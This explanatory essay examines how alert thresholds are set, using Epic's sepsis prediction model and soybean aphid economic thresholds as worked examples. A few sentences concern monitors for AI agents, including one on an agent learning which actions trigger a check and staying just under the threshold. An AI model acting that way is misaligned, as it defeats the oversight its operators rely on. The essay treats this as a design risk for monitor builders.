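# Who should set intervention thresholds for AI alert systems: experts or the models?

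## What an intervention threshold is and who can set it

An AI alert system turns a stream of observations into a score or a judgement about whether harm is likely. The observations may be a patient's pulse and blood tests, or the commands that an AI coding agent runs on a company's computers. The intervention threshold is how high the score must be before someone steps in. Lowering it means fewer harmful cases are missed, but people have to check more cases that would have come to nothing. Outside experts, the organisations that buy these systems, the people who answer the alerts and the models themselves can all help set the threshold.

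A sepsis alarm used in American hospitals is a convenient example because its parts are easy to separate. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and prompt fluids and antibiotics lower the death rate. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, sells a model that searches a hospital's electronic records for patients who are likely to develop it. By August 2025 the second version was running in 731 hospitals, according to company figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient an alert score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. Each health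 system picks the score at which an alert appears on the clinician's screen; Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation. The clinician then considers whether to start treatment.

An alert system combines an estimate of risk (the score), a threshold (25, or whatever the hospital picks) and an action (someone examines the patient and perhaps orders antibiotics). Each can fail even if the other two are sound. If the threshold is too low, even a good score will produce more alerts than a ward can handle, and a well-chosen threshold won't help a patient if nobody responds to the alert. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists the belief that the threshold is part of the model as one of the myths. One model can serve several decisions, and a doctor would normally require a higher risk to recommend invasive surgery than to send the same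 patient for a scan.

### One model at two thresholds

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. The table gives the results at a threshold of 9 and at the higher threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases, scaled from 198,494 hospital encounters (visits or stays) down to 10,000.

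| Per 10,000 encounters | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 294 | 294 |
| Correct alerts | 242 | 176 |
| Misses | 52 | 118 |
| False alarms | 1,873 | about 706 |
| No sepsis and no alert | 7,833 | about 9,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 11.4% | 20% |

A false alarm is an intervention where no harm would have followed, which here means an alert for a patient who did not develop sepsis. A miss is a harmful case in which the system did not intervene. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which here is 294 in 10,000, or 2.9%. The bottom row shows the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

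At a threshold of 9, the model catches 82% of sepsis cases, but almost nine in ten alerts are wrong because few patients have sepsis. The model flags only 19% of the patients without sepsis, but there are 9,706 of them, so false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If 10% of patients had sepsis and the model flagged the same share of each group, its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, would rise to 32%. A positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

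Moving from the left column to the right removes 1,167 false alarms and adds 66 misses, or about 18 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. A hospital choosing between these two settings should stay at 9 if it considers a missed sepsis case 50 times worse than a needless check, and move up if it considers a miss only 5 times worse. The expected-loss rule extends this comparison to every possible threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't change any patient's score or how well the model ranks patients.

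Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain why setting a threshold means trading missed cases against false alarms. In their illustration, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind of eye, so any cutoff in that range produces errors, and moving it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In their second example, breast cancer screening, lowering the threshold from a 5% to a 2% chance of cancer might raise the number of cancers caught from 80 to 95 in every 100, but also raise false alarms from 20 to 50 in every 100 healthy women. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, from a better test or a better model.

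The counts also depend on how one defines a case. The table counts each hospital encounter once, however many alerts it produced. Tuttle and colleagues counted in two ways at the Tufts hospitals around Boston, using the same patients, scores and threshold of 25. When they counted by hospital stay, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alarms for each true one. When they checked each stay hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, 4% were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

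Calibration also matters for whoever sets the threshold. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

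Dutta and colleagues warn that a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. That makes a threshold hard to transfer between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, which probably accounts for some of the spread, but a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could still miss many more cases, or raise many more alerts, than it expected.

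Even within one hospital, the same threshold can have different effects on different groups of patients. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 35% of the sepsis cases among patients under 34 and flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of the cases and flagged about a third of those without sepsis.

### Four arrangements

Experts can set the threshold in advance, as they do in clinical guidelines, and it stays the same until people change it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) gives the example of creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Two standard intensive-care scoring systems set a creatinine cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL. Staff can remember a round number and apply it consistently, but patients who fall between that number and the statistically best cutoff face some extra risk.

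Experts also disagree about thresholds, sometimes by a lot. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions about ADNEX with clinicians in different countries produced thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour justified, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. These surgeons could agree about a patient's risk and still recommend different operations.

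Under another arrangement, the organisation or person who receives the alerts sets the threshold, as Epic's customers do with the sepsis score. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) mentions a breast cancer detection tool with nine combinations of settings, and notes that vendors sell some adjustable tools with no guidance on how to choose. Wynants and colleagues argue that a calibrated risk lets even patients set their own thresholds when there is time to talk.

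An algorithm can fit the threshold to data, once or continually. Dutta and colleagues got the 9 in the table this way, by choosing the score that best balanced the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients flagged. The same procedure gave 18 when they applied it only to patients admitted through the emergency department.

Anyone who uses a fitting procedure to set a threshold adopts a view about how much each kind of error matters, even if nobody discussed it. Van Calster and colleagues object that one common formula, the Youden index, gives equal importance to the share of true cases flagged and the share of non-cases left unflagged, which is almost never right in medicine. In ovarian tumour data, Wynants and colleagues found that the threshold with the fewest total errors was a 31% risk of cancer. When they instead took the benefit of finding a cancer to be 16 times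 the harm of a needless operation, the threshold fell to 6%.

Finally, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can judge cases without a written threshold. It still acts alone above some level of confidence and escalates the case to a person below it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that this implicit threshold varies widely between models.

Almost no real system fits only one of these descriptions. At Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model's design and inputs, and the hospital group trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. The definition of sepsis came from an international consensus of specialists, and the threshold of 9 came from a formula. If the hospitals switch the alerts on, clinicians will decide how to respond to each one.

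The specialists did not set the threshold, but their definition of sepsis helped determine which alerts counted as correct. Under that definition, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, compared with 1.2% under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting. An alert that is correct under one definition can be a false alarm under the other. For a system like this, it is more useful to ask who sets each part than whether experts or the model should decide. The parts are the definition of harm, the score, the relative weight of false alarms and missed cases, the threshold itself, and the rules for changing it.

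### What pest control offers, and where it stops helping

Farmers face a version of this problem in integrated pest management, where they monitor their fields and treat only when pest numbers justify the expense. Researchers have set and revised thresholds for them since 1959. For the soybean aphid, a small sap-sucking insect, the published threshold is 250 aphids per plant. Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, explains that entomologists rounded it down from 273, and that it leaves about a week before aphids reach the economic injury level, the density at which the loss that spraying would prevent equals the cost of spraying. The aphid count is the estimate, 250 is the threshold and spraying is the action. The field is instructive because much of the reasoning behind its thresholds is public. Costs are measured in dollars, and researchers can spray neighbouring plots at different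 thresholds and compare the harvests. Iowa State University Extension's *Reviewing Decision Thresholds for Pest Insect Control* (2008) describes plots sprayed at just over 10 aphids per plant that needed several treatments and did no better than plots sprayed at 250. When critics cited newer prices to argue for a lower threshold, entomologists from several states replied in a public statement, which Iowa State University Extension's *The economics of soybean aphid* reprints. For many insects, however, Seiter writes that sporadic outbreaks make the field research difficult or impossible, so entomologists estimate a threshold from experience, and anyone setting one for a new AI monitor is in a similar position.

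The comparison has a serious limit because aphids do not react to the threshold by keeping their numbers below it to avoid being sprayed. Their numbers can double every six or seven days in the field (Varenhorst, Rozeboom and colleagues, 2026, *Soybean Aphid Populations Have Reached Economic Threshold*), whether the published threshold is 250 or 25. Insects do evolve resistance to insecticides, though, so a threshold that leads to more spraying can change the pest over the years.

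People adjust to the alerts they receive. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm so sensitive that the household learns to ignore it and ends up less safe than with a less sensitive one. Alerts can also change the data used to judge whether they were right. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and that those orders are part of the definition researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. An alert could therefore help produce the evidence that confirms it. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the four health systems switched to the new model, which is some reassurance, although an older version had already been sending alerts at all four. A monitored AI agent may respond more directly, if it can work out which actions trigger a check and keep its behaviour just below the threshold.

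## Deriving a threshold from costs and field trials

By the late 1950s, heavy use of DDT and other new insecticides had produced resistant insects and killed many of the predators that kept pests in check. In 1959 four Californian entomologists, Stern, Smith, van den Bosch and Hagen, proposed that farmers spray only when a pest was about to cost them more than the spraying would. Naranjo and Ellsworth (2009), in *Fifty years of the integrated control concept*, trace modern pest management to that proposal and the two pest densities it defined. The economic injury level is the break-even density, and the economic threshold is the lower density at which to act so that a growing population doesn't reach that level. Others later expressed these definitions mathematically. Stone and Pedigo were the first to develop an injury level, and researchers have since produced hundreds.

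### The break-even formula

Riley, in *Economic Injury Level (EIL) and Economic Threshold (ET) Concepts in Pest Management*, credits the usual formula to Pedigo and colleagues:

EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

The table explains the variables with an invented example from Seiter, a beetle that feeds on apples.

| Variable | Meaning | Apple example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of treatment | $20 per tree | Market prices |
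| V | Value of the crop | $1.50 per pound | Market prices |
| I | Injury per pest | 5 damaged apples per beetle | Field research |
| D | Crop lost per unit of injury | 0.5 pounds per damaged apple | Field research |
| K | Share of the injury that treatment prevents | 0.9 | Trials of the treatment |

Each beetle damages five apples, so the grower loses 2.5 pounds of fruit worth $3.75. Spraying prevents 90% of that loss, which saves about $3.38 per beetle. Spraying costs $20 a tree, so it pays for itself once there are 5.9 beetles per tree. This threshold would double if treatment cost twice as much, and halve if the price of apples doubled.

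A farmer can look up C and V, although the price that matters is the one at harvest, weeks after the decision. Researchers have to measure the other three for each pest, and they often combine I and D into a single number for the yield lost per insect.

Before using the formula, people still have to decide which costs belong in C and judge that one figure for the damage per insect is good enough. Riley explains that the relation between injury and yield is usually curved. Many plants lose no yield under light injury, then lose it steadily as injury increases, and have little left to lose when injury is very heavy. A straight line fits only the middle of this curve, but Riley considers it adequate for most injury levels.

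The injury level also changes over the season. In Riley's example, one insect per plant reduces yield by 15% early in the season but only 5% late, so the injury level is 0.18 insects per plant early and 0.53 late. A farmer who used the whole-season level of 0.27 would act too late at the start of the season and too soon towards the end.

The variables have counterparts in a hospital. C covers a nurse's time and the side effects of needless antibiotics. V, I and D together represent the harm untreated sepsis does, and K is the share of that harm that a prompt response prevents. If doctors are already treating a patient when the alert arrives, K is close to zero, and the alert prevents too little harm to justify C at any threshold. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because a farmer who counts six beetles knows they are there, whereas an alert score only indicates how likely harm is.

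### Acting before the break-even point

Spraying once pests reach the injury level is too late, because the insects keep multiplying while the farmer arranges the treatment and waits for it to work. The economic threshold is lower than the injury level by the amount the population will grow during that delay. Riley cites Pedigo's remark that the threshold is really a time to act, and that pest density is a convenient way to tell when that time has come.

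If a pest population doubles every week and the farmer needs a week to control it, the threshold is half the injury level. Slower treatments need lower thresholds, so farmers who rely on predators, which take longer than insecticide to work, have to start earlier. Alerts that a person must read and act on also need lead time, while a program that blocks an AI agent's command before it runs needs hardly any.

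Population growth is hard to predict for insects that fly readily from field to field. Seiter writes that entomologists usually set the threshold for these pests at an arbitrary share of the injury level, commonly 75%. Riley adds that where the risk of loss is fairly high, a cautious threshold might be half the injury level, whether or not the extra treatments pay for themselves. Such thresholds depend on how cautious the people setting them want to be, as well as on the pest's biology.

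### The soybean aphid trials

Entomologists needed three years of field work to improve on a rule of thumb for the soybean aphid. The insect turned up in North America in 2000 and reached damaging levels in most northern soybean states in 2003. In *Economic Threshold for Soybean Aphid*, Ragsdale, McCornack and colleagues (2007) combined 19 trials run in six states between 2003 and 2005 under the same protocol. They call each trial a location-year, which is one planting at one place in one season. Nine were in Minnesota, six in Iowa and one in each of the other four states.

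The researchers needed plots that differed in aphid numbers and little else. They let aphids colonise the fields naturally, except in Nebraska, where they brought some in from a nearby field. They then used insecticide to hold groups of plots at different levels of infestation. Each plot was four rows wide and about 12 metres long, and in all but one trial it was surrounded by a strip of bare ground to limit spray drift from neighbouring plots.

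The team measured infestation in aphid-days, which account for both the number of aphids on a plant and how long they feed. For example, 100 aphids on a plant for ten days make 1,000 aphid-days. Each group of plots had a target of 0, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 aphid-days, and the team sprayed the whole group once its average reached that target. They left one more group unsprayed. Every trial had at least four plots at each level, in randomised positions.

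The unsprayed plots showed what happens if a farmer does nothing, and how fast aphids multiply outdoors, where predators, disease and storms hold them back. Aphid numbers peaked at anywhere from 17 to 4,275 per plant.

At harvest the team compared each plot's yield with that of the plots with the fewest aphids in the same trial, which removed most of the effect of soil, weather and soybean variety. Those comparison plots still averaged 1,567 aphid-days, but most of these came early in the season, when feeding does no measurable harm. The team used regression to fit a line to the results and estimated a yield loss of 6.88% for every 10,000 aphid-days, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.94% to 7.82%. Aphid-days accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in relative yield, which is a strong relation for field data, but some plots lost noticeably more or less than the line predicts.

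### One calculation from start to finish

Ragsdale and colleagues calculated thresholds for 36 combinations of treatment cost, soybean price and expected yield. Take a farmer who pays $24.51 per hectare for treatment, sells soybeans at $220.46 a ton and expects 2.69 tons per hectare. The crop is worth about $593 per hectare, and treatment costs 4.13% of that:

24.51 / (220.46 × 2.69) = 0.0413

The farmer breaks even if spraying saves 4.13% of the harvest. This version of the formula omits K, the share of the loss that treatment prevents, which is the same as setting it to 100%. If treatment prevented 90% of the loss, the break-even loss would be 4.6%.

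The regression line turns that loss into aphid-days. It gives the yield, as a share of the maximum, as 0.9985 minus 0.0688 for every 10,000 aphid-days. The farmer breaks even at a yield of 0.9587:

(0.9985 − 0.9587) / 0.0688 × 10,000 ≈ 5,790 aphid-days

The published table has 5,815, and the small gap comes from rounding in the printed coefficients.

Few farmers would keep a running total of aphid-days, because it takes regular counts from early in the season. Converting the total into a single count requires the growth rate. In the unsprayed plots, aphid numbers grew by an average of 13.8% a day, so each day's count was 1.138 times the previous one. (At that rate they double in a little over five days. The average of the 19 doubling times is longer, 6.8 days, because a few slow fields pull it up.) If the count starts at one aphid per plant and grows at this rate until the daily counts add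 up to 5,815, the last day's count is:

(5,815 × 0.138 + 1) / 1.138 ≈ 706 aphids per plant

The table has 704, again because of rounding. This is the economic injury level. To allow seven days for treatment, divide by 1.138 seven times:

704 / 1.138⁷ ≈ 285 aphids per plant

The table gives a threshold of 286 aphids per plant. A farmer who could spray within three days could wait until there were 478 per plant, and one who could spray the next day could wait until there were 619.

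The delay is expensive because the population is largest at the end. By the same arithmetic, about 60% of the 5,815 aphid-days build up in the final week. This farmer would lose a further 2.4% of the harvest, worth about $14 per hectare, by spraying at 704 instead of 286.

Acting much earlier is also a problem, because nobody can tell yet whether the aphids will do much harm. At average growth, a population of one aphid per plant takes six to eight weeks to reach the injury level. Ragsdale and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict that far ahead, because weather, predators and disease can change the population's growth in that time. Farmers lose little by waiting until there are 100 aphids per plant, when the injury level is only about two weeks away, the forecast is better, and about 85% of the damaging aphid-days are still to come.

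### How 273 became 250

Across the 36 combinations, the threshold with seven days' notice ranged from 111 to 567 aphids per plant and averaged 273, while the injury level averaged 674. Ragsdale and colleagues give the threshold as 273 ± 38. That margin reflects the spread among the prices, costs and yields they chose for the table, so other prices would have given a different margin. It does not include the uncertainty about how fast aphid populations grow and how much they harm the crop.

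The threshold that farmers use, 250, is older than the average of 273. After the 2003 outbreak, entomologists agreed on a threshold of 250 aphids per plant with more than 80% of plants infested. They derived it from six of the 19 trials, presumably the six they ran that year. Seiter is therefore wrong that they rounded 273 down to 250. Varenhorst, Dunbar and Bachmann explain in *Why the 250 Threshold is Still Appropriate for Soybean Aphids* that 250 stayed in use because it fell within the limits of the new estimate and was easier to remember.

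The agreement between the two numbers is partly luck. According to UW-Madison Dept. of Entomology's *Current and Developing Soybean Aphid Scouting Protocols* (2008), researchers reported a preliminary injury level of 1,000 aphids per plant in 2003. Most of the 2003 populations grew fast enough to go from 250 to 1,000 in about a week. The later trials lowered the injury level by a third but also showed slower growth, so the threshold hardly changed.

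A single round number suits some farmers better than others. Spraying at 250 is too early for a farmer whose costs and prices put the best threshold at 567, and too late for one whose best threshold is 111. Ragsdale and colleagues were not worried about spraying too late. The loss is worth about one bushel per acre, which none of their trials could detect, though it could still add up over a large farm. The advantage of a single number is that people remember it. In a survey that Ragsdale and colleagues cite, 66% of respondents correctly identified the threshold, and fewer would probably have remembered a table with 36 entries.

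Judgement played a larger part for the whitefly, a sap-sucking insect that leaves cotton fibre sticky. Measurements narrowed the threshold to a range, and people who knew the local conditions chose a number within it. Naranjo and Ellsworth report that growers needed a threshold quickly after a new strain invaded Arizona in the early 1990s. Calculations from costs and prices put the injury level at 5 to 15 adults per leaf, and field trials of several candidate thresholds pointed to 5 to 10. Researchers settled on 5 for Arizona and the Californian desert valleys because they had seen how populations tended to develop and were concerned about sticky cotton. California's San Joaquin Valley, where the insect caused less trouble, adopted 10.

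### The three-aphid threshold

Economists working on the soybean aphid at about the same time got a very different answer. In their 2005 conference paper *A Bioeconomic Model of the Soybean Aphid Treatment Decision in Soybeans*, Olson and Badibanga modelled a field through the growing season. Aphid growth depended on temperature, and yield loss depended on aphid-days and the plant's growth stage. They could then compare how much money different thresholds saved.

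In one of Olson and Badibanga's cases, the aphids arrived in mid-July and doubled every three days, and the farmer needed a week to arrange spraying. A threshold of 500 aphids per plant was worth $37.88 an acre, 250 was worth $39.80 and 100 was worth $41.57. When the aphids arrived on 1 July and the farmer could spray twice, the same thresholds were worth $41.54, $59.77 and $71.02. They concluded that a threshold of 250 might be too high.

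Ragsdale and colleagues report that the two economists also calculated the most profitable threshold using laboratory growth rates, and got three aphids per plant. Laboratory aphids live in ideal conditions, without predators or rain, and their numbers can double in a day and a half. At that rate, three aphids become 250 in less than ten days, so a farmer has no reason to wait. At the average rate in the field trials, the same increase takes about five weeks, and a few ladybirds or a heavy storm may well stop it first.

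Growth explains only part of the difference. With a doubling time of a day and a half, Ragsdale's equations give a threshold of about 85 for the farmer in the worked example, far below 286 but still far above 3, so other differences between the two models must account for the rest. Still, field data contradict the laboratory growth rate more plainly than any other assumption, and assuming that rate removes the main argument for waiting, which is that most small colonies never become large.

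The three-day doubling time in the conference paper was more reasonable. Aphids doubled in 2.7 to 3.6 days in four of the six trials from 2003, the year of the most recent outbreak anyone could have studied in detail. They grew more slowly in all 13 later trials.

A threshold that is too low does harm that a simple model can leave out. Ragsdale and colleagues warn that early spraying not only wastes money but also kills predators that might have controlled the aphids for free, and favours resistant aphids. Economists can include such effects. *Optimal control of soybean aphid in the presence of natural enemies* added predators to a profit-maximising model and valued their control of aphids at no less than $84 million for five states in 2005.

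The three-aphid result was therefore wrong because of the growth data, and a more powerful optimiser would not have corrected it. Entomologists who had counted aphids in real fields were best placed to notice the error. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor for AI agents by fitting its threshold to staged attacks in a test environment without the real system's other safeguards. If those safeguards normally stop most attacks, the fitted threshold will be too low.

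### Costs that fall on other people

So far C has covered only what the farmer pays. Insecticide can also harm fish, groundwater, wild insects and people's health. Riley gives an extended formula that includes these effects:

EIL = (C + EC) / (V × I × D × K)

EC is the environmental cost of one treatment. In Riley's example, treatment costs 4 cents per plant, and adding an environmental cost of 4 cents doubles the injury level from 0.27 to 0.53 insects per plant. For the soybean farmer in the worked example, an environmental cost of $10 per hectare would raise the threshold from 286 to about 405 aphids per plant.

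EC has no market price. Higley and Wintersteen, who proposed the extended formula, estimated it in *A novel approach to environmental risk assessment of pesticides* (1992). They used objective criteria to rate how much risk each pesticide poses, and they surveyed farmers to find out what avoiding those risks was worth.

Lohr, Park and Wetzstein, in *Voluntary Economic and Environmental Risk Tradeoffs in Crop Protection Decisions*, later analysed 1,124 replies to that survey from growers in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio. The growers rated from 1 to 10 how important it was to protect eleven things, including groundwater, fish, birds, beneficial insects and their own families' health. The average total rating was high, between 88 and 93 out of 110 in each state. The growers also gave the loss in dollars per acre that they would accept to use one fewer insecticide treatment, if using one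 fewer was certain to remove a moderate risk to all eleven. Higley and Wintersteen concluded that thresholds that included these costs could reduce pesticide use dramatically.

Some of the damage comes back to the farmer. Cucumbers and watermelons need insects to pollinate their flowers, so an insecticide that harms bees can cost a grower fruit as well as save it. A joint injury level for pests and pollinators counts both effects. If P is the value of the fruit lost to poorer pollination, treatment pays only above this density:

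EIL = (C + P) / (V × I × D × K)

Researchers can estimate P from harvests, so it is less subjective than a survey answer. *Plant versus pollinator protection* examined thiamethoxam in cucumber and watermelon fields in the midwestern United States. Growers apply this insecticide as a seed coating, but it also ends up in the flowers. The cucumber fields had virtually no pests, yet their flowers were highly hazardous to pollinators. Watermelons contained far less of the insecticide, but they too had hardly enough pests to justify using it. Growers who plant coated seed decide to treat before any pests arrive, so they have no pest count to compare with a threshold.

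Who should set these values depends on who bears the cost. Farmers can reasonably choose C and V for their own fields, and researchers are the right people to measure I, D, K and P. It is harder to say who should set EC. Lohr and colleagues argue that farmers may judge it better than the general public because they know more about both the costs and the benefits of using less pesticide. That is a good reason to ask farmers how much of their own income they would give up, but a weaker reason to let them decide what clean groundwater is worth to a town downstream.

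A farmer who skips a treatment bears the whole crop loss but gets only part of the benefit, and so may set EC too low. Townspeople may set it too high because they get cleaner water without losing any crops. A public body that answers to both groups has a better claim to set EC than either group alone. Leaving EC out because it is subjective amounts to setting it at zero.

Even V can depend on other people's preferences. Lygus bugs were once a minor pest of lima beans, but by 1959 they had become a serious one. The bugs left the same blotches as before, but the frozen-food industry had come to want near-perfect beans. Buyers had in effect lowered the threshold, so growers sprayed more.

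Whoever sets EC may have no power to enforce it. *Integrated pest management strategies for cabbage stem flea beetle* notes that thresholds are only guidance in most European countries, though not in Switzerland. Farmers who follow a threshold that includes other people's costs give up some income, so a voluntary threshold of this kind works only if they accept the reasoning. This is a practical reason to consult them, even if they shouldn't have the final say. Similarly, a hospital that sets a sepsis threshold can count its own nurses' time, but antibiotics given after a false alarm also encourage resistant bacteria, which will harm some patients in other hospitals.

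## Choosing a threshold when the evidence is uncertain

The soybean farmer's threshold of 286 aphids per plant is based on the average aphid growth rate across 19 field trials, but few fields match that average. In the trials that Ragsdale and colleagues ran, aphid numbers doubled in 2.7 days in the fastest field (Lamberton, Minnesota), where they multiplied by 1.298 a day, and in 13.4 days in the slowest (Nashua, Iowa), where they multiplied by 1.053 a day.

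### How much the growth rate matters

The threshold depends on how fast aphids multiply during the seven days the farmer needs to arrange treatment. With the injury level held at 704 aphids per plant, the threshold falls to 704 / 1.298⁷, or about 113, in the field where they multiply fastest and rises to 704 / 1.053⁷, or about 490, where they multiply slowest.

This test exaggerates the problem, because the injury level also depends on the growth rate. Yield loss depends on aphid-days, and this farmer breaks even at 5,815. A slow-growing population spends weeks at moderate numbers, so by the time it reaches a given count, it has fed more than a fast-growing one. The last two columns of the table show the results using each field's own growth rate throughout the calculation.

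| Field | Daily growth | Threshold with the injury level fixed at 704 | Recalculated injury level | Recalculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.298 | 113 | 1,336 | 215 |
| Average | 1.138 | 286 | 704 | 286 |
| Slowest | 1.053 | 490 | 294 | 205 |

Fast growth requires more warning but also means less damage so far, and the two effects largely cancel. Across all 19 fields, the recalculated thresholds run from 205 to 286 and average 258. The average growth rate gives almost the highest threshold this calculation can produce, so a farmer unsure about growth has a reason to act a little before 286, and the rounded figure of 250 may well be the better threshold.

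Varying yield loss across its 95% confidence interval moves this farmer's threshold between about 250 and 330. Prices, costs and expected yields matter more, because they produced the published range of 111 to 567. For soybean aphids, a farmer gains more from looking up current prices than from a better estimate of how fast aphids breed.

For the alfalfa weevil, uncertainty about the biology affects the threshold more than uncertainty about prices. *The Probabilistic Economic Injury Level* (Peterson and Hunt, 2003) gave most of the inputs to the break-even formula a probability distribution instead of a single value. Only the cost of treatment was fixed, because a farmer knows it when deciding whether to treat. A computer drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs and calculated an injury level from each. The middle 90% of the results ran from 3.2 to 8.8 larvae per stem, with a median of 4.9.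 The damage per unit of injury accounted for 72% of the variance, the price of hay for 5% and the effectiveness of the insecticide for less than 1%. The damage figure came from one study over two seasons, so another field study would narrow the range far more than a better price forecast.

Peterson and Hunt suggest that university specialists calculate such a distribution every year and let growers choose a threshold from it. A cautious grower might pick 4.1 larvae per stem, because only a quarter of the simulated injury levels fall below that. A grower who would rather risk some damage than pay for a needless spray might pick 6.1. This is a sensible division of labour, but a percentile doesn't reflect how much each kind of mistake costs. For a grower who cares only about average profit, the best choice is 4.9, which the ordinary formula gives with average inputs, so uncertainty about the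 damage is not in itself a reason to spray earlier.

### Counts close to the threshold

Farmers also have to estimate how many pests they have. Even in the aphid trials, once more than 80% of plants had aphids, researchers counted only five plants per plot. In JCS Marketing's *Economic Thresholds Are Cornerstones of Integrated Pest Management*, the plant pathologist Neil McRoberts points out that the decision is least certain when the count is close to the threshold. Pests gather in patches, so a precise estimate takes a large sample, and growers have limited time.

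Suppose a farmer counts aphids on 20 plants and treats the field if the average is above 250 per plant. Suppose also that counts vary between plants with a standard deviation equal to their mean. If the field's true average is 500, the sample average will wrongly fall below 250 about 1% of the time, and if the true average is 300, it will do so 23% of the time. If the true average is 240, the farmer will wrongly treat 43% of the time. Counting 80 plants would cut the error rate at 300 from 23% to 7%, but would take four times the work.

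Mistakes close to a well-chosen threshold usually cost the farmer little, however, because treating and waiting cost about the same there on average. Mistakes cost more when the true number is far from the threshold and the sample is badly off, or when the threshold itself is in the wrong place. The same applies to an alert score, so reviewers would often do better to check whether the threshold is in the right place than to spend hours arguing over cases just on either side of it.

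### Minimising the expected cost of wrong decisions

Even an accurate insect count can leave a farmer unsure what will happen next. In *Uncertainty in pest control thresholds*, Yu, Wilkerson and colleagues (1994) built this uncertainty into the threshold for the corn earworm, a caterpillar that attacks soybeans. They defined loss as the cost of a wrong treatment decision, averaged it over the probability distributions of the unknown factors, and chose the threshold with the lowest average loss. The main unknown was when the adult moths would start arriving.

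In a hypothetical example, spraying costs $10 an acre and kills every caterpillar. If the moths began arriving weeks ago, most of the caterpillars have already hatched. If the moths have only just started arriving, many more will hatch, so each caterpillar the farmer finds today implies a larger loss.

| When the moths arrived | Probability | Loss per acre for each caterpillar counted | Threshold if the farmer knew |
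|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | $1 | 10 |
| Mid-season | 50% | $2 | 5 |
| Late | 20% | $5 | 2 |

Suppose the farmer counts four caterpillars. Spraying wastes $6 if the moths came early and $2 if they came in mid-season, so the expected cost of wrongly spraying is 0.3 × $6 + 0.5 × $2, or $2.80. Waiting is a mistake only if the moths came late, when the farmer loses $20 of crop to save $10 on spraying, a net loss of $10. The expected cost of wrongly waiting is 0.2 × $10, or $2.00, so the farmer should wait. With five caterpillars, the expected cost of wrongly spraying falls to $1.50 and that of wrongly waiting rises to $3.00, so the farmer should spray. The two costs are equal at about 4.3 caterpillars.

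A farmer who relied on the most likely arrival date would have used a threshold of 5, and one who took the probability-weighted average of the three thresholds would have used 5.9. The expected-loss threshold is lower than both because a late arrival is unlikely but expensive. The method can also account for losses other than money, as Yu and colleagues do with a loss function that covers several kinds of loss at once.

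Some uncertainty doesn't change the threshold. In *Economic Thresholds Under Uncertainty with Application to Corn Nematode Management*, Moffitt, Hall and Osteen (1984) studied lesion nematodes, tiny worms that damage corn roots. They treated the number of nematodes in a field as random and looked for the threshold with the highest expected profit. With a fixed dose of pesticide, that threshold was the same as if the number had been known all along. The farmer counts the nematodes before deciding, so only what is still unknown after the count can change the threshold.

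When Moffitt and colleagues chose the dose as well as the threshold, they arrived at 1.76 pounds of the pesticide aldicarb per acre whenever there were more than 18 nematodes in 150 cubic centimetres of soil. From only eight observations, they estimated that each nematode in the sample meant a loss of 0.46 bushels per acre, with a standard error of 0.74. At the same dose, the threshold would be 7 if the true loss were one standard error higher, while the nematodes would appear to do no harm if it were one standard error lower. Their method was sound, but the data were too limited to support a threshold of 18 over one of 10 or 40.

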